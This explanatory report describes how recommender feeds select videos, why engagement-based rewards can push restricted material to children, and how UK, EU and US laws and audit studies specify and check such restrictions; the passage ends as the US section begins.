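# Restricting what recommender systems show to children: how the rules are specified and how compliance is audited

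## How a recommendation feed works and where a restriction for children enters

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, for each user. Social media and video services use these systems to fill their feeds, the streams of clips or posts that users scroll through without searching. The order of a feed depends largely on predictions of what each user will watch, like or share, based on records of what that user and others did before.

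Some of what people upload is unsuitable for children, and the law bars services from showing them some of it. A restriction is a rule requiring a service to keep certain material out of certain users' feeds or show it there less often. "Child" and "minor" both mean a person under 18 unless a law defines them differently. Personalised recommendations are the main way children encounter harmful material online, according to *Protecting children from harms online* (2025), a summary of decisions by Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the UK's Online Safety Act 2023.

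### One video's route to the screen

Suppose someone uploads a thirty-second clip that promotes extreme fasting, and a 14-year-old opens the same app that evening. According to TikTok's description of its For You feed, a new video first goes through moderation. Automated systems and human moderators remove videos that break the service's rules and make some others ineligible for recommendation because they don't suit a broad audience. The feed draws only from videos that pass. TikTok also hides overtly mature videos from the accounts of users aged 13 to 17 everywhere on the service.

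If moderation misses the clip, it stays in the pool. The pool holds too many videos for the service to score each one carefully every time someone opens the app, so a step that takes less computation, called retrieval, first gathers a short list of candidates. The social network X (2026) gathers candidates from accounts the user follows and uses a machine-learning model to find others from accounts the user does not follow. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) simulates a service with a standard industrial design. The simulated service retrieves about 100 candidates from three groups: videos by creators the user follows, the fastest-spreading 1% of videos across the service, and videos close to a numerical profile of the user's interests. The fasting clip could come from any of these groups. If a teenager has watched a few dieting videos, her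 profile is already close to the clip, so retrieval could select it even if she does not follow its creator.

In the next stage, ranking, a more accurate model predicts how the user will respond to each candidate. TikTok's list of predictions includes whether she will like it, share it, finish it, skip it or mark it "not interested". The ranking model is more accurate because it can use more information. *OneMall* (2026), on the shopping recommender of the Chinese video company Kuaishou, explains that the retrieval model must handle facts about the user and facts about the item separately, while the ranking model can also use facts about the pair, such as the user's recent clicks on items with the same tag.

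The service then merges the predictions into one score. In the simulated service the score of video *v* for user *u* is a weighted sum:

$$s_{uv} = a\,m_{uv} + b\,q_v + c\,n_v + d\,f_{uv}$$

Here *m* measures how well the video matches the user's interests, *q* measures its quality, *n* favours new videos, *f* favours social ties, and the weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* set how much each term counts. The live short-video platform in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (2025) had instead been multiplying together one factor for each predicted response, and its engineers tuned the factors by hand according to how the feed performed. As written, neither formula has a term for the viewer's age or the video's suitability for children, so the fasting clip scores well if this user looks likely to watch it. Engineers therefore have to add a restriction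 separately, by removing the clip before scoring, lowering its score, or striking it from the ordered list afterwards.

Platforms adjust the ordered list before the user sees it. TikTok replaces top-ranked videos that are too similar to one another, for instance because they share a sound. It also applies further rules at several points, one of which keeps videos by under-16s out of recommendations. *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) describes a pipeline in which the user's device reorders the list a final time, so an inspector who looked only at the server's list would miss that change. The stages have also begun to merge. *UNIQUE* (2026) describes a single system for retrieval and ranking at the Chinese search company Baidu. Since January 2026, that system has handled retrieval for every request in three of the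 main app's feeds, including short video. A child-safety rule attached to one stage may need revising if that stage is merged into another.

Finally the clip plays, the 14-year-old watches 25 of its 30 seconds, and the service records that. Kuaishou turns each showing of an item, and the user's response to it, into a training sample for its models. Her next batch of candidates will reflect what she just did.

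### How the feed learns

Those 25 seconds are an engagement signal, which is behaviour that the system records and uses as evidence of interest. Watch time is an implicit signal because the user gives it without meaning to, whereas a like is explicit. TikTok relies heavily on implicit signals, according to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026), and some users complain that pressing "not interested" changes little. Inaction can also be a signal. Baidu's system, for example, takes in the last 100 items it showed a user, including those the user did not click.

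Engineers use such signals to compute a reward, the number that a learning system is built to maximise. *Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) treats a video as "watched" once watch time passes 50%. Under that rule, the fasting clip gets a 1, and a clip that the same girl abandons after ten of its thirty seconds gets a 0. A piano lesson watched to the same point as the fasting clip would also get a 1, so the reward does not distinguish between them.

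The simplest formal model of this kind of learning is the contextual bandit. *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a series of rounds. In each round the algorithm receives a context, a list of numbers describing the user, then picks one option, observes the reward of that option alone, and updates its estimates. In the paper's version, the expected reward of option *k* in context *c* is $\mu_k^T c$, a weighted sum of the user's features, and the algorithm learns the weights $\mu_k$ from experience. For example, a feed might receive the context "aged 14, evening, three dieting videos today", show the fasting clip, observe a reward of 1, and raise its estimate for that clip in similar contexts.

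The algorithm learns only about videos it shows, so it has to balance exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means choosing what has drawn the most engagement so far, such as another dieting video for this user. Exploration means trying something uncertain to find out how much engagement it draws, such as a cookery clip nobody like her has seen. Every new upload needs some exploration, and the simulated service first shows each one to a random audience roughly 200 to 500 times. If more than 15% of those showings lead to engagement, the video enters the general pool, and if it gets more than 100 interactions an hour, it joins the pool for distribution to everyone. Children may be among the first viewers, when hardly anyone has had the chance to report the video.

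Regret is the reward lost compared with always making the best choice. Over *T* rounds,

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_t^{*} - r_t \right)$$

where $r_t^{*}$ is the reward of the best option in round *t* and $r_t$ the reward of the option the algorithm picked. If the feed shows a cookery clip that earns 0 when the fasting clip would have earned 1, that round adds 1 to the regret. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a parent who wants certain films kept from a child even though recommending them could bring a high reward. Measured against the unrestricted best choice, obeying that parent counts as a loss, so low regret is no evidence that a feed suits a child. Real feeds are more elaborate than a bandit, since they order hundreds of candidates at once and train large models on logs. They share the bandit's basic limitation, though: whatever the reward leaves out, the learning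 leaves out as well.

To recognise the fasting clip as harmful, the service needs a different tool, a classifier. This is a model that estimates how likely an item or a user is to belong to a category. For example, it might give the clip a probability of 0.8 of promoting an eating disorder. The service picks a threshold and acts on everything above it. A false positive is a harmless item that scores above the threshold, such as a video by someone describing her recovery from anorexia. A false negative is a harmful item that scores below it, such as the fasting clip if the classifier rates it as ordinary fitness advice. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful videos but also withholds more harmless ones.

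Both errors are common in practice. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to label videos as harmful or not from their text descriptions, then compared 100 of its labels with human ones. Its precision was 59%, so about four in ten of the videos it flagged were harmless according to the human labels. Precision does not measure how many harmful videos a classifier misses.

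### The links that must all hold

For a restriction to keep the clip off the 14-year-old's screen, several separate things have to go right.

| Link | What has to happen | How the clip gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Someone defines a category that covers the clip | The rule names eating disorders, and the service files fasting under diet advice |
| The item | Moderators or a classifier recognise the clip | The caption uses slang that the classifier has never met |
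| The user | The service recognises the account as a child's | The girl entered a false year of birth when she signed up |
| The ranking | The feed applies the rule to this clip for this account | Moderators labelled the clip, but the retrieval step does not use the label |
| The check | Someone tests what children's accounts receive | One of the faults above goes on for months |

Ofcom said in its 2025 decisions that no single measure is enough and that measures have to work together. Its *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* has separate parts on governance, age assurance (any method of establishing or estimating a user's age), content moderation and recommender systems.

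Modest errors at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a service recognises 90% of restricted videos and 90% of children's accounts, applies the rule correctly 99% of the time, and makes these mistakes independently. It then withholds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 80%, of the restricted videos that would otherwise have reached a child, and about one in five gets through. These failures are not spread evenly. A child whose account is not recognised as a child's has no protection from any restricted video, while a video that the classifier misses can be shown to every child on the service.

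One response is to apply the restrictions in cases of doubt, as Ofcom's Code does. Its measures for children's feeds cover every UK user unless the service has established by a highly effective method that the user is an adult. They also cover videos that the service has some reason to suspect are harmful, based on tags, user reports or the uploader's record, even if no moderator has confirmed it yet. This approach, which Ofcom calls precautionary, reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Some adults get a child's feed until they prove their age, and some harmless videos are left out of children's feeds until a moderator clears them.

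From outside, it is often hard to tell which step of a restriction failed. Xue and colleagues found one case where it is fairly clear. On accounts they had registered in Italy as belonging to 13-year-olds, TikTok sometimes blocked a search for "alcohol" but returned results for the Italian "alcol". TikTok evidently had a rule and a record of the account's age, so the step that failed was recognising the Italian term. Their main comparison is harder to interpret. They ran ten accounts with an age of 13 and ten with an age just over 18, collected more than 7,000 videos, and found little difference between what the two groups saw. The feed may have ignored age. But moderation that removed most harmful videos for everybody would also make the two groups look alike, and GPT-4o labelled fewer than 10% of the videos in either group's feeds as harmful.

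### Items, sequences and design features

The restrictions described so far apply to single videos that are objectionable at one viewing. People also ask services to restrict sequences of videos that are each acceptable alone but harmful when repeated. *Investing to protect teen wellbeing on YouTube* (Beser and Graham, 2025) describes safeguards for videos that are "innocuous in a single view" but could be a problem for some teenagers if repeated. YouTube began with videos that compare idealised body types and videos that show intimidation or fights without contact. In March 2025 it added get-rich-quick advice, portrayals of cheating and pranks, and clips that encourage teenagers to ridicule others. YouTube spreads these videos out rather than removing them.

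A filter that examines one video at a time cannot do this, because every video in the run would pass. The rule has to refer to what the user has already seen, for instance by capping the number of body-comparison videos in any fifty, and whoever checks compliance has to look at whole sessions. Some of the UK duties in Ofcom's Code cover only material that is risky because of its nature, not because of the fact of its dissemination, so they fit individual items much better than sequences. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), by contrast, requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks, including risks to minors. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, applied that law to rabbit holes, which are runs of increasingly similar recommendations that follow from a user's earlier engagement. Its examples were videos about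 sadness, isolation and body image.

By contrast, design features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications work the same way whatever the video is about. The Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026 concerned features of this kind. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's concern that infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode", and TikTok's reply that the findings are "categorically false". Removing the scroll would change how long a child watches, but it would not by itself take the fasting clip out of the feed. The focus here is therefore on restrictions on items and sequences, and design features are included only where a law ties them to the feed. The DSA sometimes does this. According to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services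 Act* (2026), the preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook in July 2026 named infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications together with the personalised recommendation algorithm.

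## Why maximising engagement can lead to restricted material

A reward computed from watch time does not account for whether the law or a parent allows the viewer to see a video. An algorithm that maximises this reward will therefore recommend restricted material whenever that material holds attention better than the alternatives, even if nobody at the company intended it to.

The service begins with exploration, showing the newly uploaded fasting clip to a few hundred users, including the 14-year-old. Most of the others swipe past, but she lingers, perhaps out of curiosity or perhaps because she already worries about her weight. The log is the same either way. The service's estimate of her interest rises, so her next batch contains more dieting videos. She watches some of those, and the estimate rises again.

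The new data tend to confirm that estimate, because they come only from videos the feed has shown her. Suppose the same girl would finish 65% of piano lessons but happened to skip the first two. Her estimated interest in piano drops and the feed stops showing her lessons, so it collects no data that could correct the mistake. After a week, the log contains plenty of evidence that she watches dieting videos but very little about what she would have watched instead.

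Three faults can combine to put restricted material in a child's feed. The reward does not include the rule against showing that material. It also counts attention as preference, even when the attention comes from distress or compulsion. And the system recommends more of what the child watches, and the child then watches more of what it recommends, so the feed narrows around one subject. Fixing any one of these faults would not fix the other two.

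### A reward that leaves out the rule

Suppose, with invented figures, that viewers finish 50% of the permitted videos in a feed and 62% of the restricted ones. If a finished video earns a reward of 1 and any other video earns 0, each place in the feed earns 0.50 on average with a permitted video and 0.62 with a restricted one. The algorithm does not need many showings to detect the difference. After 200 of each kind, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance variation) is

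$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{200} + \frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

The gap of 0.12 is about 2.4 times that. As the evidence builds up, the algorithm gives restricted videos every place except the few it keeps for exploration.

| How the feed fills 100 places | Restricted videos | Finished videos, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted videos only | 0 | 50.0 |
| Half of each kind | 50 | 56.0 |
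| Highest reward, with 10 places for exploration split evenly | 95 | 61.4 |
| Highest reward, no exploration | 100 | 62.0 |

From the first row to the last, the number of finished videos rises by 12 per 100, and the violation rate (the share of recommendations that break a restriction) rises from 0 to 100%. The objective includes only the increase in finished videos.

Even a small gain would eventually lead the algorithm to fill the feed with restricted videos. If viewers finished 51% of restricted videos instead of 62%, the algorithm would need roughly 150 times as many showings to detect the difference from permitted videos as reliably, but one extra finished video per 100 would still be enough. If viewers happened to prefer the permitted videos, the same algorithm would show hardly any restricted ones.

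Real feeds are less extreme, because people tire of repetition and services limit runs of similar videos. But finish rates vary from person to person, so a personalised system can favour restricted videos for some children even if the average finish rate for those videos is low. If most teenagers swipe past fasting clips and a few finish nearly all of them, the system will show the clips to those few.

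In 2018, Balakrishnan and colleagues measured how often a recommender breaks a rule that is not part of its reward. They took film ratings from a public database, assigned each user a random age, and ruled out certain genres for certain ages. In 50,000 recommendations, a version that learned from ratings alone broke the rule between about 22,000 and 27,700 times, depending on the set-up. A version that applied the rule as a filter never broke it, but had somewhat higher average regret, at 0.21 to 0.23 per recommendation compared with 0.17 to 0.18 without the filter. Because the ages were random, the ratings could not have depended on them. The violations therefore show that the recommender did not take the rule into account, but are not evidence that forbidden films are especially appealing.

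In a November 2018 note quoted by the technology publisher Packt, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company's research had found that people engaged more with posts that came close to breaking its content rules, even though they did not like them. This happened wherever Facebook drew the line. The company responded by showing such posts to fewer people. These rules applied to all users, so the finding is only indirect evidence about material that adults may see and children may not.

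Companies keep engagement rewards because they bring users back. Cunningham (2023) reported in *Ranking by Engagement* that users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently stayed with a service longer, and spent more time on it, than users in the same experiments without such ranking. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users of an Indian app similar to TikTok with random posts. Over a month, these users spent 35% less time on the app than 6 million users who kept the usual feed. A company that replaced its engagement reward with something safer might also lose some of its users' time, depending on the replacement.

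### Attention without approval

Even without any rule about what can be shown, a reward based on watching could be a poor measure of what viewers want. Researchers use "revealed preference" for what people's behaviour suggests they want and "stated preference" for what they say they want. Someone who stares at a video that upsets her reveals a preference for it, but she might say she didn't want it if asked.

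Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how much engagement and user satisfaction diverge. In February 2023 they recruited 806 adult users of Twitter, now X, in the United States. For each user, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking put first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. The researchers expressed the differences between the two lists' ratings in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings spread.

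The engagement ranking picked tweets that expressed more anger than those shown in date order, by 0.47 standard deviations, and readers said they felt angrier after reading them, by 0.27. They also felt slightly more anxious and sad, and slightly happier. When asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, people rated the engagement ranking a little better than date order overall, by 0.06, but worse on political tweets, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people said they wanted on most subjects, but not on politics, where the extra anger was also greatest.

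Researchers have since tried building feeds from what people say they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants described their ideal feed in an interview, then compared the resulting feed with a baseline. They preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29%, and had no preference in the remaining 23%. When participants set up their feeds through a structured manual process, their preferences split almost evenly. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable posts. When asked to build a feed for an invented person, participants chose more reliable sources than those in an engagement-maximising feed, and found the result more satisfying. The researchers had excluded four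 people whose stated preferences matched their behaviour, so the study describes how people experience the gap but cannot show how common it is.

None of these studies included children, and none measured compulsion. They make it plausible that the 25 seconds a 14-year-old spends watching the fasting clip overstate how much she wants to see it, but they don't show by how much.

A better measure of preference would still not account for the rule. If the girl sincerely said she wanted more fasting videos, a feed built on stated preferences would supply them. Similarly, when Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by stated preference, the new lists contained less anger but about as much hostility towards the reader's political opponents, because readers did not object to it.

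### How quickly a feed narrows

Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025, *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*) measured how fast TikTok's feed responds to what an account does. In the summer of 2024, they ran 42 automated accounts, each with an interest in gaming, food or both. When a video matched its interest, the account liked it, watched it again and followed its creator. It skipped most of each video that didn't match. The share of matching videos began to climb after an average of 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. In most runs, the climb started within 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of browsing. Over about a week, matching videos made up 67% of what the gaming accounts saw and 52% of what the food accounts saw.

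About a third of the videos shown to the gaming accounts were still about something else, and the topic of one video made little difference to the topic of the next. The next video was about gaming 68% of the time after a gaming video and 67% of the time after any other video. The feed seems more likely to have moved to a new mixture and stayed there than to have kept narrowing. Accounts that received more matching videos also saw fewer different hashtags, partly because videos on one subject share tags.

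Baumann and colleagues had no neutral accounts for comparison, because TikTok removed the ones they tried to run. Their accounts also liked, rewatched and followed every time, which few people do. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. Their accounts searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. They never pressed "like". Cooking made up 44.5% of those 200 videos, against 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. Fitness reached 38% and sports betting 44.5%, each against 1.5%. After an initial search, watching was enough to make betting about 30 times as common in the feed, although TikTok has policies that limit gambling content.

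Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether a user can undo this. They copied an account's viewing history onto several new accounts, then had the copies behave differently. In the cooking test, cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for copies that kept watching it, 16% for copies that skipped it, and 4.75% for copies that marked it "not interested", about the same as for an account with no history. When accounts that had been skipping a topic started to watch it again, it returned in 11 of 15 runs across the three topics. For accounts that had used "not interested", it returned in 5 of 15. The button works as one more signal, and later watching can outweigh it, so a child who marks dieting videos "not interested" may be shown them again if she later watches one.

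A feed might respond differently to subjects that moderators watch closely than to harmless ones such as cooking and gaming. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) tested material closer to the restricted kind. It describes a program that learns by trial and error which actions make TikTok's feed show a chosen topic and mood. The program obtained twice as much negative mental-health content as a control run. Because it was designed to seek such videos, the result shows that a persistent viewer can steer the feed towards them, but not how often teenagers do so without realising it. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that the European Commission's preliminary finding of November 2026 rests on a similar concern about TikTok, and that the company called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate".

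### How much comes from the user's own choice

In all these tests, the accounts chose what to watch and the feed adapted to their choices. Some researchers conclude that critics blame algorithms for what users would have sought out anyway. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) make the most careful case for this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They pointed out that a test account can show what YouTube recommends, but not what a real person would have watched without the recommendations.

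Hosseinmardi and colleagues took the viewing histories of 125 real people, many of them heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three followed fixed rules, such as always playing the video at the top of the sidebar. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had, and the difference was largest for the most partisan viewers. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos. The researchers concluded that recommendations, if anything, moderated what people watched.

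This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube, by itself, was leading ordinary viewers to political extremes in the early 2020s. It covers the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, so earlier claims may have been right at the time. The word "preference" also calls for caution. YouTube was already making recommendations to the real people when they watched their videos, and these may have influenced their histories. The mechanical accounts had no interests of their own, so they could not reproduce what happens when an anxious viewer picks the most gripping video on offer and the next recommendations reflect that choice.

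In Kalra's experiment in India, a random feed cut the number of hateful posts about minorities that users saw by 27%, so personalisation had been adding to their exposure. But the proportion of these posts that users passed on rose by 18%, and those with the strongest taste for them left the app most readily and reported spending more time on other apps. Among users who had seen the most hateful posts before the experiment, the random feed cut exposure by 49%, from 38 posts a month. Among those who had seen the fewest, exposure rose from 10 posts a month to about 13, so personalisation had been reducing the number they saw. These results fit well with the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that it is a mistake to choose between blaming the algorithm and blaming the user, since many of these effects come from the interaction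 of the two.

Most of this dispute, however, is irrelevant to a restriction that applies whatever the child prefers. Suppose the 14-year-old would find and watch ten fasting clips a week on her own, and the feed gives her six. By Hosseinmardi and colleagues' measure, the feed has moderated her viewing, but it has still broken the rule six times. Averages can also hide violations. In the second YouTube experiment, the average homepage recommendation became moderate, but a few far-right videos were still appearing there when the test ended after 90 videos. Each of them would violate a rule against showing such videos at all.

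User choice matters more in judging how much good a restriction will do. A child who wants fasting videos can still look for them outside a restricted feed. When Xue and colleagues searched TikTok for risky terms, GPT-4o labelled about 28% of the results as harmful for both child and adult accounts, compared with fewer than 10% of the videos in the feed. So the feed may be the main source of harmful videos for children who aren't looking for them, but a minor one for those who are determined to find them.

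The dispute also matters for laws that require a company to reduce the risks its system creates, because someone then has to work out what the system contributed. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes a way to do this with a service's own records. Recommenders choose partly at random, so for each video the service shows, it could also log another that it might have shown the same user, and how likely each was to be shown. Comparing what users did after each kind of video then gives the average effect of the algorithm's choice, even if users' tastes influenced which two videos were candidates. The method needs no new experiment on users, which is an advantage when the users are children, but it does need the candidate lists and probabilities, which an outsider running test accounts cannot see.

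## What UK, EU and other laws require feeds to withhold from children

To build a restriction into a feed, engineers need to know whom it protects, what it covers and what the feed must do. Auditors also need to know what counts as a breach. Laws on children's feeds answer these questions differently, and each leaves some unanswered.

| Law | Whom it protects | What it restricts | What the service must do | Status in December 2026 |
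|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act, with Ofcom's Code | Under-18s | Listed kinds of harmful content | Keep it out of children's feeds or, for some kinds, make it less prominent | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 28 | Minors | No fixed list | Take appropriate and proportionate measures | In force, with voluntary guidelines |
| California SB 976 | Under-18s | Personalised feeds | Get a parent's consent first | Feed rule survived a challenge in 2025; stricter age rule due on 1 January 2027 |
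| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Under-18s | Personalised feeds | Get a parent's consent first | Rules final; due to apply from 25 January 2027 |
| Australia's minimum-age law | Under-16s | Social media accounts | Take reasonable steps to stop them holding accounts | In force since 10 December 2025 |
| UK under-16 regulations | Under-16s | Access to social media platforms | Check ages and keep under-16s out | Before Parliament; planned start 26 May 2027 |

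### The UK's list of harmful content

The Online Safety Act sorts material harmful to children into three kinds. Primary priority content is pornography and material that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Priority content includes bullying, graphic depictions of serious injury, dangerous stunts, encouragement of serious violence or of taking harmful substances, and abuse or incitement to hatred based on characteristics such as race, religion or disability. Non-designated content is any other kind that poses a real risk of seriously harming more than a negligible number of UK children.

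A service must run its systems in a way that aims, within proportionate limits, to stop children of all ages from coming across primary priority content. For the other two kinds of content, it must protect children in the age groups at risk. Ofcom (2026) summarised these duties in March, saying that services must not make primary priority content available to under-18s or push other harmful content to them in their feeds.

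Both duties concern how a provider designs and runs its service, so one fasting clip reaching the 14-year-old does not by itself prove a breach. The Act sets no violation rate above which a service fails, so Ofcom has to judge whether the system as a whole was adequate.

Small differences can decide how a video is classified. A clip that promotes extreme fasting probably counts as eating disorder material, because the Act also covers behaviours associated with eating disorders. A clip that only mocks people for their weight is closer to what Ofcom calls body stigma content. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) listed body stigma and depression content among the new types of harm that services had to address under Ofcom's children's codes. Neither appears in the Act's own lists, so both are non-designated. A service has duties only for the kinds of non-designated content that its risk assessment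 has identified.

In October 2026 Ofcom recommended that both become priority content, according to Reed Smith's tracker *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. If the law changes accordingly, the duty will no longer depend on what each service's own assessment finds.

### Ofcom's three measures for feeds

The Act sets the duties, and Ofcom's Code recommends ways of meeting them. The measures on recommender systems, numbered PCU E1 to E3, date from the July 2025 version of the Code. According to Ofcom's *Online safety regulatory documents*, that version expired on 2 November 2026, but its replacement did not alter these three measures. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* (2026), which led to the replacement, only added two measures on responding to crises. Ofcom submitted more amendments on 16 November, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and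 Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). Such drafts lie before Parliament for 40 days before Ofcom can issue them.

E1 deals with primary priority content. It applies to services that children are likely to use, that have a medium or high risk of carrying such content, and that run a recommender system on a part children can reach. The provider should exclude anything "indicated potentially to be primary priority content", on the basis of "relevant available information", from children's feeds.

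Ofcom asks the provider to take three steps:

1. Identify what relevant information exists.
2. Design the recommender system to take appropriate account of it.
3. Make sure that the system, once it is running, does keep the content out.

For the fasting clip, the first step might find a revealing hashtag, and the design step connects it to the feed. The last step should catch faults such as a moderator's label that the retrieval model doesn't use.

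The word "potentially" means that suspicion is enough to trigger the measure, but it sets no probability threshold. If a classifier scores the clip at 0.8, the provider would struggle to defend leaving it in the feed. At 0.2, two careful providers could reach different decisions and both believe they had followed E1.

The word "available" limits what E1 requires. The measure does not recommend any specific kind of proactive technology, meaning software that looks for harmful content without relying on reports. A service that collects few tags and reports therefore has less to act on under E1, although its separate moderation duties may require it to find out more.

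E1 stops applying to a video once moderators review it and decide that it is not primary priority content. Children's feeds can then recommend a wrongly suspected video, such as one about recovery from anorexia. E1 sets no deadline for the review, though elsewhere in the Code Ofcom asks large and riskier services to set performance targets for moderation. A video cleared under E1 can still fall under E2, for example if a moderator decides that the fasting clip does not promote an eating disorder but is body stigma content.

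All three measures treat a UK user as a child until a highly effective age check shows otherwise. E1 therefore still protects a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 at sign-up, unless she also gets past the age check. A service that runs no such check has to treat all its UK users as children and apply the exclusions to all their feeds. Ofcom asks services that allow primary priority content, and meet the other conditions for E1, to use highly effective checks, so those services will have both users treated as children and users shown to be adults.

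E2 covers priority content and any non-designated content the provider has identified. The provider can either exclude this content from children's feeds or give it "a low degree of prominence". When deciding, it should consider its own risk assessment, including the risks to different age groups, so it might exclude a violent clip for 13-year-olds and only demote it for 17-year-olds. Even when moderators have confirmed that a video is priority content, E2 allows the provider to keep it in children's feeds with low prominence.

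Ofcom gives no number for "low". Suppose one service limits violent videos to 1 in every 100, and another moves each of them 50 places down the list. A child who watches 40 videos will probably see no violent ones on either service. A child who watches 300 will see about three on the first service, but on the second she will see every violent video that would otherwise have appeared in the first 250 places. In an endless feed, moving a video down mostly delays it, yet both services could claim to have made violent videos less prominent.

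One reason not to set a numerical limit is that prominence differs between a feed that plays one video at a time and a page of thumbnails. Another is that a service might treat a permitted share as a quota. But without a limit, an outside auditor has trouble deciding whether a feed passes. Under E1, the expected number of recognisable violations is close to zero, so even a few are worth investigating. Under E2, four violent videos in 500 could mean heavy demotion on a service full of such videos, or no demotion on a service that has hardly any. The auditor needs to know how often they would have appeared without the measure, and usually only the company can find that out.

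E3 applies to large services (more than 7 million monthly UK users) that have a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of harmful content other than bullying. The provider should let children give negative feedback on any recommended post or video, whether or not it belongs to one of the legal categories. That item must then stay out of the child's feed, and the system should make similar ones less likely to appear. Other users must not be able to see the feedback, so a girl can reject a classmate's dieting video without the classmate finding out. Ofcom does not specify how similar another video must be, or how much less often it should appear.

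### What following the Code achieves

Providers have a strong incentive to follow the Code. The UK government told Parliament in a memorandum that a provider that follows all the relevant measures counts as having complied with the corresponding duties. In the letter *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*, Ofcom's head of online safety, Griffiths (2026), writes that a provider may instead use its own methods if they meet the duties equally well. A provider that does so must also record what it did, why that satisfies the duties, and how it considered users' privacy and freedom of expression.

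This gives companies only as much certainty as the wording allows. A company that demotes violent videos slightly can argue that it has followed E2 and so has complied with the Act. To dispute that, Ofcom would have to argue about what "low" means. Ofcom has not treated the matter as closed for every service. In May 2026 it stepped up its scrutiny of TikTok and YouTube after they failed to set out how they would make their recommended feeds safe for children (Ofcom, 2026).

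### The EU's general standard

Article 28 of the DSA requires online platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure "a high level of privacy, safety, and security" for them. Unlike UK law, it does not list harmful content. It also does not define how sure a platform must be that a user is a minor, or require platforms to process extra personal data to find out.

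The European Commission added some detail in guidelines published in July 2025, which cover all platforms accessible to minors except those run by micro and small enterprises. According to *Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors* (2025), platforms should modify their recommender systems to lower the risk that children encounter harmful content or get stuck in rabbit holes. Platforms should also give children more control over their feeds and prioritise explicit signals from children over behavioural ones.

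That last recommendation concerns the reward. Under the guidelines, the 14-year-old's explicit statement that she wants fewer dieting videos should count for more than the 25 seconds she spent on the fasting clip, which is a behavioural, or implicit, signal. The guidelines do not ban watch time as a signal, but they advise against relying on continuous tracking that captures all or most of what a child does on the platform.

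"Prioritising" explicit signals over implicit ones could describe very different designs. Suppose a child watches 200 videos in an evening, marks two "not interested" and picks two topics from a menu. If the platform gives each of those four choices ten times the weight of one viewing record, the choices have a total weight of 40 and the viewing records 200. The platform could truthfully report that it ranks an explicit signal above an implicit one, yet viewing records would still influence the feed more. A stricter platform might use viewing records only to break ties between videos on topics the child has chosen.

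Ofcom's E1 and E2 limit what the feed shows, whatever it has learned, while the EU's advice on signals limits what it learns from. The EU approach could slow a feed's drift towards dieting videos even when each video is acceptable alone. That approach alone would not keep out a fasting clip that a child had explicitly asked for. To do that, the platform would also need a content restriction, and would have to decide for itself what to restrict.

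The guidelines also have a weaker legal status than Ofcom's Code. Following them is voluntary and does not guarantee compliance with Article 28. But the Commission uses them as its reference point when it assesses platforms, and national regulators may do the same. A platform that ignores them will therefore have to show that it reached a high level of safety some other way. Large platforms have further duties to assess and reduce risks under Articles 34 and 35.

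### US laws that restrict personalisation

Laws in New York and California restrict feeds that select or order posts using information about the user, rather than listing harmful content. Both states call these feeds "addictive feeds".

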